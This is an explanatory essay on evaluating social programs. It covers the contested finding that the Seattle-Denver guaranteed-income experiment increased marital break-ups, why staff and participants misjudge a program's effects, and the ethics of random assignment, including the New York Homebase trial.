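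In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that the payments had increased break-ups. In their final report, covering the first three years, white couples on five-year plans separated at a rate 53 percent higher than the controls, and black couples at a rate 57 percent higher. Hispanic couples showed no difference. On the three-year plans, the increases were 10 percent for white couples and 16 percent for black couples, and neither was statistically significant.

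The director of the experiment later wrote that the researchers had considered only how much people worked when they designed it. They began studying marriage seriously after the first results looked bad. The finding may still be true, but unplanned results are more likely to be flukes.

Politicians took the finding seriously. President Carter had proposed cash and jobs for poor two-parent families, partly to stop welfare from splitting them up. At hearings in November 1978, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan said the world could live with men working three hours less a week, "but breaking up families is a large event." When a Labor Department official called the effects marginal, Moynihan asked whether a 60 percent increase was marginal. Opponents of Carter's plan cited the experiment. A later study of the hearings concluded that the experiment had persuaded key politicians that an affordable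 guaranteed income would not keep families together.

Others made the finding sound worse. The economist Martin Anderson wrote that break-ups had risen by 430 percent among white couples with the $3,800 guarantee, but the figure covered only this subgroup in the first six months.

### The choices behind the disagreement

The economists Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker reanalysed the same records and published their full results in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1990. An earlier summary, Cain and Wissoker (1988), in *Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?*, reports that couples who got only the payments broke up 14 percent more often than the controls, a difference that was not significant. They put the lasting effect at 5 percent or less. These are the decisions that separated the two teams:

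- **Training.** Most couples who got the payments were also offered job training and counselling. Hannan's team combined them with the couples who got payments alone, and adjusted for training as if it had the same effect with or without the money. Cain and Wissoker kept the groups apart. Among couples with children, this left 473 with payments only, compared with 870 who were offered both.
- **Length of follow-up.** The original estimates covered the first three years, while Cain and Wissoker used all the years of the experiment. A wife who already wanted to leave had a reason to do so while the payments lasted, so an early count could mistake break-ups that came sooner for extra ones.
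- **Three-year and five-year plans.** Hannan's team emphasised the five-year plans, although 69 percent of the couples had been assigned to three-year ones. The staff had also chosen the five-year controls several months late, after the couples most likely to drop out had gone. Cain and Wissoker therefore put all the controls together.
- **Couples who dropped out.** Twenty percent of the control couples left the study, compared with 12 percent of those who got payments. A wife who was receiving payments had good reason to stay in the study after a separation, but a wife in the control group did not.

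The last point could matter a great deal. Suppose 20 of every 100 couples in each group separated, but four of the separated control couples had already left the study. The researchers would count 20 separations against 16, and the payments would appear to have increased separations by a quarter. Nobody traced the couples who left, so the size of this bias is a guess. The 14 percent figure doesn't depend on that guess, because Cain and Wissoker calculated it before adjusting for drop-outs.

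Their strongest argument comes from the original team's own results. The plans with the lowest guarantee, which gave a separated wife no more than she could already get from welfare, appeared to increase break-ups the most, by 82 percent among white couples on five-year plans. The most generous five-year plans increased them by only 14 percent. If the money was helping wives to leave, the most generous plans should have had the largest effect.

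Hannan's team explained the result by saying that couples in the experiment knew exactly what they would get if they separated, and that the payments were easier to claim than welfare and carried less shame. Cain and Wissoker replied that a mother determined to leave would soon find out about welfare, so ignorance could delay a separation but would rarely prevent one. Neither side had direct evidence about shame. Hannan and Tuma answered the 1990 article in the same issue of the journal and stood by their conclusion.

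Cain and Wissoker went too far in claiming to have refuted the finding. Separating the groups gave them a cleaner comparison but made their estimate much less precise. With 473 couples in one group, 547 in the other and about one couple in five breaking up, the confidence interval around their 14 percent increase would run from roughly a 10 percent decrease to a 50 percent increase. Their result is therefore compatible with no effect, but also with an effect nearly as large as the original estimate.

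### A problem in Seattle

More recent work casts doubt on the data that both teams used. In *What Did We Learn from the North American Income Maintenance Experiments?*, Riddell and Riddell (2025) analysed Seattle and Denver separately and found that the increase in break-ups came entirely from Seattle. They also found no sign of an increase in a similar Canadian experiment in Manitoba.

Random assignment appears to have failed in Seattle. The control families all joined in December 1970, but half of the families who were to get payments joined between August and October 1971. In between, the near collapse of Boeing, the city's main employer, had pushed unemployment to 14 percent. Before the payments began, the men in the payment group earned less than the controls and were more often on welfare. Losing a job can strain a marriage, so these couples may well have been more likely to separate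 even without the payments.

This explanation is better than either side's in 1990, and it makes the original finding very weak evidence of harm. It also gives reason to question the long-term loss of earnings that Price and Song reported, because their data came from the same two cities. The loss may still be real, since Riddell and Riddell found that the payments reduced work by 10 percent for men and 21 percent for women in Denver, where the groups were comparable at the start.

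The Manitoba records even suggest that the payments helped couples. Staff had asked husbands and wives about their marriages, but the answers stayed on paper until Riddell and Riddell digitized them. Families offered the payments reported more happiness and more satisfaction with their marriages than the control group, and women's satisfaction with how the couple shared the housework was 27 percent higher. The couples knew whether they were getting the money, so gratitude may account for some of the difference in their answers.

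### Recent cash trials

American researchers have tested cash payments again since 2019, and Riddell and Riddell summarise several of the trials. Few of the trials included questions about couples. In one that did, Pilkauskas and colleagues gave low-income families a single payment of $1,000 during the pandemic and found no effect on relationships between partners, mental health or financial hardship. In a follow-up, Jacob and colleagues again found no effect on hardship or mental health. Jaroszewicz and colleagues gave people $500 or $2,000 and found no improvement in their finances, health or wellbeing.

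These results suggest little harm and little benefit, but they don't test the old finding well. A single payment is a much smaller change than three years of guaranteed income, and the government was also sending out large sums at the time. The trial by Vivalt and colleagues is a closer match. It paid low-income people in two states $1,000 a month for three years. Participants worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the control group, and their partners worked less by about the same amount. But the money went to individuals, with no larger payment for a wife who left, so even this trial lacked the incentive to separate that had worried Moynihan.

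A new experiment on marriage would also have to be far larger than the one in Seattle and Denver. If a fifth of couples in the control group separate, researchers would need about 3,400 couples in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 14 percent increase in that rate. That is seven times the number who received payments alone in the earlier experiment.

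## Why do staff and participants fail to notice harm?

A counsellor who knows a few dozen couples would not notice a harm that researchers need thousands of couples to detect. Staff also see only the people who got the program, so seeing more of them would not solve the problem. In the invented mentoring trial, 59 of the 100 youths with mentors stayed out of trouble. The mentors would probably regard that as a success, and most could name boys who had done well. They could not tell from their work that 70 would have stayed out of trouble without a mentor.

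Even a mentor who knew that figure would learn little from his own cases. If about three of his ten youths would have reoffended without him and about four would with him, he would still have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing three or fewer reoffend. The harmful program would therefore often look harmless or even helpful.

People learn well from experience when they find out quickly and clearly whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that expert intuition needs regular patterns and good feedback. A weather forecaster who predicts rain knows by the next evening whether it fell. Social workers rarely learn how people fared afterwards compared with how they would have fared without help. A mentor may hear that the police have arrested a boy he worked with, but nobody can tell him whether the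 boy would have been arrested without the mentoring.

### Improvement that would have happened anyway

In 2014 Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues listed 26 reasons why a useless or even harmful therapy can seem to work. Some lead people to see a change that never happened, as when a patient remembers having been worse than he was. In others, the patient really does improve, but because of something outside the therapy, such as growing older. The rest involve improvement that almost any treatment could produce, for instance by giving the patient hope. They wrote the list for psychotherapists, but much of it applies equally to mentors and probation officers. The list doesn't show how often each mistake occurs.

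Regression to the mean is probably the hardest of these to recognize. People with an unusually bad result tend to have a more ordinary one next time, because the first was partly due to bad luck.

Suppose a town has 1,000 teenagers. Half of them have a 10 percent chance of arrest in any year and the other half a 30 percent chance, and these chances never change. In the first year the police arrest 50 teenagers from the first half and 150 from the second, and a court sends all 200 to a program. If the program does nothing, the police will arrest 5 of the 50 and 45 of the 150 in the following year. Arrests in the program group fall from 200 to 50, although no teenager has changed. The town still has 200 arrests, because the police also arrest 150 teenagers they did not arrest in the first year.

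If the program were harmful and raised the group's second-year arrest rate from 25 to 35 percent, arrests would still fall from 200 to 70. The staff would see a 65 percent drop and have good reason to be proud of it.

The same thing happens with measures of distress. If the average score on a questionnaire is 50 and scores a month apart have a correlation of 0.6, people who score 80 today will average 50 + 0.6 × 30 = 68 next month. A counsellor who made these clients 5 points worse would still see them improve by 7 points on average, to 73.

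Kahneman met Israeli flight instructors who had noticed that cadets usually flew worse after praise and better after a scolding, and had concluded that scolding worked. But they praised unusually good flights and scolded unusually bad ones, so the next flight would tend to be closer to the cadet's average whatever they said. A boot camp instructor who shouts at boys on their worst days would be misled in the same way.

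Young offenders often grow out of crime. A probation officer who meets a boy at 17 and hears six years later that he has a job and a baby may reasonably feel that the years of effort worked. Many boys who never had a probation officer settle down at the same age, but the officer doesn't meet them. Changes in the economy can mislead staff in the same way. In Moving to Opportunity, employment rose about as much in the control group as among families offered vouchers, but a housing counsellor could easily have credited the vouchers with the rise.

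### The people staff stop seeing

Staff know most about the participants who stay. Suppose 30 of the 100 youths in the mentoring program drop out, and 20 of them reoffend. Of the 70 who stay, 21 reoffend, bringing the total to 41. The mentors may know only about the 70, whose reoffending rate is 30 percent, the same as the control group's. So even mentors who compared the two rates would conclude that the program was harmless, because their figure omits the dropouts. The young men who come back after the program to say thank you are also a poor sample of those who took part.

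The bias can also run the other way, because people who recover quickly leave and those who do badly remain. The psychiatric researchers Patricia and Jacob Cohen called this the clinician's illusion in 1984. If a clinic takes ten new patients a month, and nine recover in a month while the tenth needs 27 months of treatment, then on any given day it has 9 short-term patients and 27 long-term ones. The long-term patients are a tenth of those who come but three-quarters of those the doctors see that day.

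Staff who underestimate how often people recover without help may give their program too much credit. A doctor who thinks an illness rarely passes by itself will credit the treatment when a patient recovers. Staff who provided debriefing may have made a similar mistake, because they met assault survivors in the first days, when most were at their worst, and many of those survivors would have recovered within months without help.

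Late harms also go unnoticed because the people who see them did not run the program. Children who attended Tennessee's pre-kindergarten program started kindergarten ahead of their classmates. By sixth grade they had fallen behind, but their teachers had no particular reason to think about a class the children had attended at age four. The girls in Perth returned their dolls after a weekend, and the births came years later.

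### Rapport as a proxy

Staff who can't observe the final outcome judge the program by proxy measures that are easy to observe, such as attendance, enthusiasm and trust. Rapport is an attractive proxy because it seems necessary for helping anybody. A boy who dislikes his counsellor, for example, is unlikely to take advice from him.

But staff can build real rapport with participants without helping them. In a summary of the thirty-year follow-up, quoted by Gottfredson, McCord granted that the program had succeeded in "establishing rapport between social workers and teenage clients". None of the objective measures showed that it had improved the clients' lives. Rapport can even accompany harm, as with the after-school leader who got on best with the pupils and laughed at their stories about drugs.

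Lilienfeld and colleagues describe four biases that help such errors persist. People assume that things are as they see them (naive realism), and they notice what fits their beliefs more readily than what doesn't (confirmation bias). They also tend to think one event caused another because it came first (illusory causation), and they overestimate their own influence (the illusion of control). A mentor who sees a boy do well after a long talk can make all four mistakes. If the boy does badly, the mentor can blame the boy's family or decide that he needed more mentoring. Powers and Witmer were careful researchers, but when they found no benefit in 1948, they still expected one to appear as the boys matured.

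People can make these mistakes without being vain or dishonest. Even a conscientious worker who reviewed every case file would make most of them, because the files don't show what would have happened to participants without the program.

### Did the teachers in Charleston get it wrong?

Staff opinion can be compared directly with trial results for Positive Action Through Holistic Education (PATHE), the tutoring and counselling program that Gottfredson tested in Charleston. In the program's last year, the researchers surveyed the teachers. Depending on the school, 62 to 94 percent agreed that PATHE had a positive effect on discipline problems, and 80 to 100 percent said the same about academic achievement.

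The trial's results on behaviour were less favourable. In six of the seven schools, the pupils who got the extra help scored higher on measures of problem behaviour than the controls. Across all the schools, the only significant difference on the seven measures was that treated pupils reported more involvement with drugs.

The teachers rated all of PATHE, including its changes to how whole schools were run. The trial tested only the individual services, for which a typical pupil met a specialist about 18 times in a year, so this is not a clear case of staff approving of a program that did harm. Gottfredson evaluated the school-wide changes separately, without random assignment. After the first year, pupils in the participating high schools reported less delinquency and drug use and had fewer suspensions, while those in a comparison school did not change significantly. The teachers may therefore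 have been right that discipline improved.

They also had some grounds for their opinion about achievement. Among the twelfth graders, 76 percent of those assigned to extra help graduated, compared with 42 percent of the controls. In the first year, 77 percent of the treated pupils moved up to the next grade, compared with 70 percent of the controls.

PATHE shows that teachers can be broadly right about the classroom and still miss a harm outside it. Teachers rarely see pupils use drugs. Even a teacher who did would need to know how many similar pupils without a tutor were using drugs to tell whether tutoring had increased drug use.

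### Do caseworkers choose better than chance?

If caseworkers learn from experience which programs help which people, they should be good at matching the two. *What is the Value Added by Caseworkers?* (Lechner and Smith, 2003) examined this in Switzerland, where caseworkers at local employment offices decided which program each unemployed person should join. Lechner and Smith used unemployment and social security records from 1998 to estimate how likely people were to find work after each program, then compared the caseworkers' choices with other ways of filling the places.

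Lechner and Smith found that caseworkers' choices of program led to about the same employment rate as random assignment would have. A statistical rule based on each person's recorded characteristics would have led to a substantially higher rate, even with the limited number of places in each program.

The caseworkers may have lacked the skill or knowledge to choose well, as one would expect without outcome feedback. A caseworker who sends a bricklayer on a computer course learns whether the bricklayer found a job, but not whether a different course would have led to one sooner. Lechner and Smith suggest two other explanations. Some caseworkers may have been trying to give the most expensive help to the people in greatest need, instead of raising employment as much as possible. The federal authorities also required each region to fill a minimum number of places, which may have distorted the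 choices. If either explanation is right, the caseworkers could have been better judges than their results suggest.

The study had no random assignment either. It compared people with similar records, so its estimates could be wrong if the caseworkers responded to something the records left out, such as how motivated a client seemed. The evidence is good reason to doubt that caseworkers are skilled at this task, but it doesn't prove that they know nothing.

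Lechner later helped test whether a computer system could improve caseworkers' choices. In the pilot offices, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers statistical predictions about which program would suit each client. The caseworkers remained free to choose and largely ignored the predictions, so the trial couldn't show whether following them would have helped people find work. It did show that professionals may stick with their own judgement even when given statistical predictions.

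### Participants' gratitude

Asking participants may not reveal harm, even though they know things about their own lives that staff don't. In the Cambridge-Somerville study, two-thirds of the treated men who returned a questionnaire said the program had helped them. Some said it had kept them out of trouble, although just as many treated men as controls had a conviction.

The two-thirds figure also covers only the men who replied, 113 of the 253 who were treated. This means that about 75 men, or 30 percent of the treated group, are known to have said that the program helped. Men with fond memories of their counsellors were probably more likely to reply. And some of the 75 may have been right, because a program that does harm on average can still help many people.

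People who attended debriefings gave similar answers, including the earthquake helpers who improved less than those who stayed away. In an Australian trial by Rhonda Small, Judith Lumley and colleagues, midwives debriefed women who had given birth by caesarean section, forceps or vacuum extraction. Nearly all the debriefed women rated the conversation as helpful. Six months later, slightly more of them than of the controls were depressed, but the difference was not statistically significant. The American peacekeepers liked debriefing better than the stress management class, but it did not speed their recovery.

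These ratings conflict with the trial results less than they seem to. A woman who has had a frightening birth may value an hour with a midwife who explains what happened, and she can fairly call it helpful without claiming that it lowered her risk of depression. A hospital is mistaken if it treats her answer as evidence that it did.

Parents and teachers also thought highly of D.A.R.E. when Joseph Donnermeyer, a sociologist, surveyed them in the 1990s. Lynam and colleagues suggested a reason in their ten-year follow-up. Many adults believe that teenage drug use is much more common than it is. When they see that most D.A.R.E. pupils don't have a drug problem, they compare this with their mistaken expectation and credit the lessons for the difference.

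### Job training

*Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (2021), by Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, is the most thorough comparison of participants' judgments with a program's estimated effects. It covers three American programs for people who were poor or out of work. Each program had a randomized trial in which participants also judged how the program had affected them, though the question was worded differently in each.

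The largest trial tested services under the Job Training Partnership Act, the main federal training program for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s. It randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, usually giving two-thirds of them access to the services. About 18 months later, interviewers asked people in the program group whether the training or other help had "helped you get a job or perform better on the job".

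The researchers' 2012 presentation, *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, sets the answers beside the trial's estimates. The intervals below come from its standard errors.

| Group | Said the program helped | Effect on earnings over 18 months (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 22 and over | 65% | $751 ($288 to $1,214) |
| Men aged 22 and over | 63% | $538 (−$205 to $1,281) |
| Women aged 16 to 21 | 72% | −$45 (−$623 to $534) |
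| Men aged 16 to 21 | 67% | −$777 (−$1,685 to $131) |

Only the adult women clearly gained, but a larger share of the young men, who appear to have lost money, said the program had helped. The young men's loss may not be real, because the interval includes zero and official wage records showed a smaller loss of $381. Four groups are also far too few to establish a pattern. Still, the table shows that about two-thirds of a group can praise a program whether or not it raised their earnings.

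Smith and colleagues then divided these groups by characteristics such as schooling, ethnicity and length of unemployment, and found about as many significant correlations between verdicts and estimated effects as chance would produce. They also used another method, which assumes that someone at a given rank in the program group's earnings would have held the same rank without the program. By this method, more favourable verdicts were associated with better effects among adult women but worse effects among young men.

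*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2006), an earlier version of the analysis, reports that even among people who had earned nothing in the 18 months, over half said the program had helped them get a job or do better at one. They may have been thinking of jobs they hoped to get later, since it's hard to see what else in their working lives they could have had in mind.

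### What the verdicts followed

However, people were more likely to say the program had helped if they were earning more afterwards or if their earnings had risen since before they joined. Neither is a good way to judge a training program. People often apply for training just after losing a job or having their hours cut, and many would soon have found work again without it. Their earnings would often have recovered anyway, just as arrests fell in the invented town, so a before-and-after comparison makes the program look far better than it was.

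Participants also judged classroom training in a trade and subsidised work with an employer more favourably than help with looking for a job, which cost much less. Smith and colleagues suspect that people assumed more help must do more good, instead of reasoning from what had happened to them. But the more expensive services may really have been more useful or more pleasant. Judgements also varied greatly from one site to another, perhaps because some offices had friendlier staff or better local jobs to offer.

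The government used the same two proxies as the participants, judging its local training offices by how many people found work and how much their earnings had changed. An office could therefore improve its record by choosing applicants who would have found jobs anyway.

The evidence that participants misjudge a program's effects has weaknesses too. The trial's estimates for small groups are imprecise, and the true effects may not have differed much between groups, so the analysis could have missed a modest relationship between participants' answers and the effects on their earnings. The question was also vague. Someone whose pay hadn't risen might have found a job that was safer or closer to home, and would have been right to say the program had helped. Smith and colleagues take both objections seriously. Their results mean that such answers can't replace an estimate of the effect on earnings,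 even if many of them were sensible.

### Why people overrate what helped them

Participants may rate a program generously out of gratitude. After months with a kind counsellor, they may feel that a poor rating would be a judgement on the counsellor, particularly if the counsellor hands out the form.

People also tend to value something more because they worked hard or suffered for it, which psychologists call effort justification. A man who has given up eight weeks of evenings for a course has a motive to believe it was worthwhile. A boot camp graduate, who has been through far worse, may have an even stronger one. This could help explain why people also praise programs as unpleasant as prison visits and boot camps after going through them, although none of the trials tested this explanation.

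People can also believe they have improved because they remember the past as worse than it was. Smith and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Michael Conway and Michael Ross in which students were chosen at random to take a study skills course. The course didn't work, and afterwards the participants rated their skills no higher than the controls did. But they believed they had improved, because they now remembered their earlier skills as poorer than they had rated them at the time. Asking participants at the end of a program how much they have improved invites this error. Asking them to rate themselves before and after avoids it, but can't separate the program's effect from the effects of everything else that happened in between.

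### What staff and participants can detect

Staff and participants can usually recognize harms from experience when they come quickly, are easy to see and would rarely happen without the program. If three boys collapse during a forced run in the heat, the instructors don't need a control group to know that the run caused it, because the boys would not have collapsed sitting in a classroom. The same goes for a patient who leaves a debriefing in panic, or a fight that breaks out ten minutes after two rival groups arrive at a youth club.

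Even experienced staff are unlikely to notice a rise in reoffending from 30 to 41 percent, because it takes two years to appear, much of it happens out of sight, and reoffending is common anyway. Staff can also raise false alarms. For example, a counsellor whose client dies by suicide may blame a treatment that had nothing to do with the death.

Even visible harm may go unaddressed if people don't feel free to report it. An instructor may keep quiet about an injury to protect a colleague, and a boy in custody may reasonably fear what will happen if he complains. A program that relies on staff and participants to notice harm therefore needs a way for them to report problems to someone who doesn't run it.

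Participants are the best source on how a program treated them. A prisoner can say whether the guards humiliated him, and a mother can say whether she could get to the clinic by bus. People can also report whether the promised sessions took place and whether they are willing to continue. These things matter in themselves, and they affect whether a program can work, because even an excellent treatment can't help people who leave after the first visit. Participants may also point out harms that researchers hadn't thought to measure. One example is the Welsh pupils who believed that their teachers disliked them for being on a course, though a trial would still have to establish whether the course had changed how teachers behaved.

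An evaluator needs to hear from the participants who left as well as those who stayed. If 70 of 100 participants finish and 63 of them say the staff treated them with respect, the program can report 90 percent approval. If only 6 of the 30 who left would agree, approval among all 100 is 69 percent.

### Asking about the missing comparison

Better questions might make participants' verdicts more useful. In two of the three programs in the 2021 book, verdicts had essentially no relationship to estimated effects. In the third, Connecticut's Jobs First, Smith and colleagues found a modest relationship, mainly among older participants. Jobs First limited how long families could receive welfare and let them keep more of it while they worked. The survey asked people whether they agreed that the time limit had made them go to work sooner than they would have otherwise, rather than whether the program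 had helped. That question covers a single outcome, which people largely controlled, and requires them to compare it with what they would have done without the limit.

The wording may explain the better result, as Smith and colleagues suspect, but Jobs First also served different people and worked differently. Three programs are too few to tell which of these made the difference.

They propose going further and asking participants to estimate the percent chance that they would have a job today if they had not taken part. If the average answer is 50 percent and 60 percent of participants have jobs, their answers imply that the program raised employment by 10 percentage points. Another version asks participants to imagine 100 similar people whose program was unexpectedly cancelled and say how many would now be working.

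These questions make the missing comparison explicit, but participants may be no better than staff at guessing what would have happened without the program. Researchers could check by adding the questions to a randomized trial and comparing participants' guesses with the control group's outcomes. If 58 percent of the control group had jobs, the program would have raised employment by only 2 points, and participants would have overestimated its effect by 8 points.

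## Is it ethical to assign people to social programs by lot?

Testing a program against a control group means turning away some of the people who ask for help. In 2010 New York City did this with Homebase, a program that offered counselling, job training and emergency rent money to families in danger of losing their homes. Over about four months, the city used a computer to randomly select 208 households for Homebase and 207 others to be refused. The refused households got a list of other agencies to try. The city planned to keep them out of Homebase for two years and see how many ended up in shelters.

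The objection to assigning people by lot is that a family needs help now and the caseworker could provide it. She refuses because the researchers need somebody to go without, not because another family needs the help more. If the family becomes homeless, the researchers record that as a result. The family bears the risk so that taxpayers and future applicants can benefit from the findings. One pregnant mother in the control group called Homebase her only hope, according to Legal Services NYC's *LSNYC Bronx Client and Attorney Featured in Times Homebase Article* (2010). Manhattan's borough president, Scott Stringer, accused the city of "making guinea pigs out of its most vulnerable", as The Tech's *'Control group' in NYC homeless study denied aid* (2010) reports.

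### Is being left out a loss?

The objection that a lottery denies people help assumes that the program helps. The boys in Cambridge and Somerville who were left out by a coin toss missed years of friendly attention and ended up no worse off, and perhaps better. The girls in Perth whose schools didn't get the dolls fared better than those whose schools did. Nobody could have known this beforehand, which is the best argument for a trial.

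Giving an untested program to everyone is still experimenting on people. *Terracotta*, an article about software for classroom experiments, argues that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class exposes pupils to the same risk of inferior teaching as a controlled experiment would, but has only an impression of whether it worked. If the new method is harmful, the whole class gets it and the teacher may use it again next year.

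Defenders of trials can overstate this argument. On the earlier estimates, only about 2 to 4 percent of crime prevention programs do harm, and many more do little or nothing. So someone left out of a typical untested program probably doesn't lose much, but the estimates don't show that they are safer. The argument also works badly for some kinds of help, such as food parcels, because a hungry family knows without a trial that it would rather have one.

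### Equipoise

Medical ethicists consider a trial acceptable when there is equipoise, which *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Freedman, 1987) defines as genuine uncertainty about which of the treatments is better. If doctors know that one is better, they must offer it.

Taken literally, this would make trials almost impossible. Researchers usually test a treatment because they have some reason to think it works, and the first few results will favour one side. Freedman calls this version, in which the evidence for the two treatments must balance exactly, theoretical equipoise. The alternative, clinical equipoise, requires only that the expert community has not reached agreement. A doctor who strongly prefers one treatment can still take part, as long as she recognises that competent colleagues prefer the other. She should tell patients about her preference and explain that other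 experts disagree. Freedman also requires the trial to be good enough that it is likely to settle the dispute.

This definition is hard to apply to social programs. If everyone who runs a mentoring program is sure it works, the experts seem to agree, and a strict reading would forbid the trial most worth doing. Freedman answers that a preference matters ethically only if it rests on public evidence that would convince the profession. But this helps only if the profession is hard to convince, and mentors who see only the youths they mentor can all be convinced by the same misleading experience.

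A better version of equipoise for social programs would count agreement only when it rests on comparisons with people who did not get the program. Most new programs would then be in equipoise, even if their staff were confident in them. Cash and food would not be, at least on whether they make recipients better off in the short run. Trials of such help need a different justification, usually that there isn't enough for everyone.

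### Did the city know that Homebase worked?

Critics of the Homebase trial had a good argument that if the program worked as well as the city claimed, no one should be denied it. In September 2010 the city called the program highly successful because more than 90 percent of the families it helped had stayed out of shelters.

Seth Diamond, the homeless services commissioner, replied that families who knew to look for Homebase might have been resourceful enough to manage without it. The results later showed he was right. Rolston, Geyer and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of the Homebase Community Prevention Program*, followed the 295 families with children for 27 months. Of those with access to Homebase, 92 percent stayed out of shelters, but so did about 85 percent of the controls. The city's figure was accurate but a very poor measure of the program's effect.

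The trial also suggested that the controls had lost something:

| Outcome over 27 months | Homebase | Controls (adjusted) | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent a night in a shelter | 8.0% | 14.5% | −6.5 points (−14.0 to 1.0) |
| Average nights in a shelter | 9.6 | 32.2 | −22.6 (−45.4 to 0.2) |

The intervals are calculated from the narrower 90 percent intervals that Rolston and colleagues published. Neither result is quite statistically significant by the usual standard, though both suggest a benefit. If the first estimate is right, about nine of the 145 control families entered a shelter because they did not get Homebase.

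The evidence has other weaknesses. Before the trial, the control families had spent an average of 10.4 nights in shelters and the Homebase families 1.2. Long stays by a handful of families caused the difference, and the researchers adjusted for it. Homebase families who entered a shelter also stayed about half as long as the controls who did, which is odd because Homebase provides no services after a family enters one.

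NYC Department of Homeless Services' *Study Demonstrates Homebase Services Keep More Families Out of Shelter* (2013) was too confident in presenting the results as a clear success. Coalition for the Homeless' *Bloomberg Officials Tout Meager Findings of Prevention Study* called them unimpressive because Homebase had saved only 22.6 nights, while the average shelter stay was 13 months. That comparison is unfairly harsh because the 22.6 nights are an average over all the families, most of whom never entered a shelter.

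The researchers' decision to use a one-sided test is hard to defend, because the test could not have shown that Homebase increased the use of shelters. They expected no such harm, and reasoned that the city would treat a harmful result like a null one. But a city has a more urgent reason to close a harmful program than a useless one. And if the justification for refusing people help is that nobody knows what the program does, the trial should be able to detect harm as well as benefit.

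### Scarcity, lotteries and waiting lists

When a program has more applicants than places, someone will miss out whether or not there is a trial. A lottery gives everyone the same chance. First come, first served favours people who hear about the program early and can take a morning off work to queue. If staff choose instead, they may choose badly. The Swiss caseworkers' choices did no better than random assignment would have.

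Staff may still be able to recognise an emergency. If 300 families apply for 150 places and 30 will be on the street within a week, the program can admit those 30 and hold a lottery among the other 270 for the remaining 120 places. The trial then can't show how well the program works for the most desperate families, but admitting them is usually worth that loss of information.

The scarcity has to be real, though, and for Homebase that's debatable. The department had just cut $20 million from its budget, which supports the city's case. But WNYC's *Council Members Call Homeless Experiment Unethical* put the cost of the study at roughly $500,000. Homebase cost about $2,235 per family, so the city could have helped all 207 control households for about $460,000, less than it spent on the study. It therefore couldn't honestly have told those families that it had no money for them. The study was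 still a reasonable use of the money, because without it the city would have kept spending more than $20 million a year without knowing whether the program worked.

A waiting list is gentler because everyone eventually gets the program, and the lottery decides only who goes first. This works better for a parenting course than for eviction help, because a family that will lose its home in March can't use help that arrives in September. The comparison also ends once the control group enters the program. A six-month waiting list would have missed the later harm from Tennessee's pre-kindergarten and the births in Perth, and the control groups would then have received the harmful programs too.

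### Consent

Applicants to Homebase signed a consent form, but they had little choice. At a council hearing, Stephen Levin of Brooklyn pointed out that a family that refused to sign would not get Homebase either, "so of course you're going to sign it". Howard Rolston, who led the evaluation, answered that any other arrangement would have damaged the study. He was also right, because hardly any families would enter the lottery if they could refuse it and still get help.

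WNYC reported that families who refused to take part in the study would be shut out of the program for two years, like the controls, but according to the final report they were barred only during the enrolment period. The shorter bar is much fairer, though even a few months is a long time for someone facing eviction.

Consent given in these conditions doesn't prove that a trial is fair, because desperate people will accept bad terms. Some ethicists have still wanted to rely mainly on consent and drop the requirement of equipoise. Paul Miller and Charles Weijer replied, as *In the Literature* (2004) recounts, that professional duties and wider social standards must still limit what researchers may ask people to agree to. That seems right for Homebase, where uncertainty about the program and a shortage of places could justify the lottery, and participants' signatures added little to that justification.

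### Welfare experiments in court

In the best-known American court cases over social experiments in the 1970s, poor people objected to being included in an experiment rather than left out of one. New York wanted to test two projects that required welfare recipients to take public jobs in return for their benefits or risk losing aid. The larger project covered areas with about a quarter of the state's welfare cases. Recipients sued, arguing that the state could not constitutionally treat them differently from people elsewhere in New York.

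Judge Henry Friendly rejected that argument in the Second Circuit's *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973). He wrote that a state could legitimately try to improve welfare and could use controlled experiments to do so, instead of having to choose between doing nothing and changing the rules for everyone. The court did temporarily block one rule that stopped people's aid for 30 days if they lost a hearing. Friendly also described the experiment as designed for the good of all, including the participants, even though it threatened to cut off their income.

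To discourage unnecessary treatment, Georgia's experiment charged Medicaid patients, whose care had been free, $2 for most visits to a doctor and up to $25 for a hospital stay. Federal officials agreed that an ethics board should review the accompanying surveys, because the questions might embarrass people, but they didn't think the charges needed review. In *Crane v. Mathews* (1976), Judge Moye of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia found that this made no sense, because the charges might keep poor people from seeing a doctor or leave them with less money for food. He gave the state 45 days to submit the charges to a board and let the board decide whether they put anyone at risk.

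The government began removing this protection in 1982, when it waived the requirement for experiments with Medicaid charges. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects From Regulations* (1983) then exempted research on public benefits generally. A presidential commission on research ethics had asked for boards to keep reviewing experiments that reduced people's benefits. The department refused, partly because many if not most of the projects could be described as reducing benefits, but that is a good reason to review them. The department did require written consent for projects it judged to endanger participants. Under the current rule, agencies must also list exempt projects publicly before the projects begin, as NDSU's *Exemption Category 5* explains.

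A later case shows how officials can misuse the word "experiment". In 1992 California cut welfare payments, supposedly to test whether this would encourage people to work. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Beno v. Shalala* (1994), the cut applied to about 826,000 families, except for a control group of 5,000 chosen at random. The state planned to study 10,000 of the families who lost money and ignore most of the rest. In its application, it stressed savings of $420 million a year. The court sided with the recipients.

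The usual arguments for a trial fail here. The families who lost money knew they were worse off, at least at first, and there was no scarce new benefit to share out. Even if the effect on work was uncertain, that could justify cutting payments to at most 10,000 families, not to 800,000 whom nobody would study.

### Stopping early

Researchers can limit the damage from a harmful program by appointing an independent committee to check the results during the trial. On Freedman's account, a trial should stop once the committee believes that no open-minded expert who saw the results would still favour the treatment that is doing worse.

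The committee can't simply stop the trial at the first significant difference. If a program has no effect and the committee tests it at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5 percent level each time, it has about a 14 percent chance of wrongly finding an effect at least once. Committees therefore demand stronger evidence at the early checks. They can reasonably accept weaker evidence for stopping a program that seems harmful than for declaring one a success, because participants could be harmed while the committee waits for more evidence.

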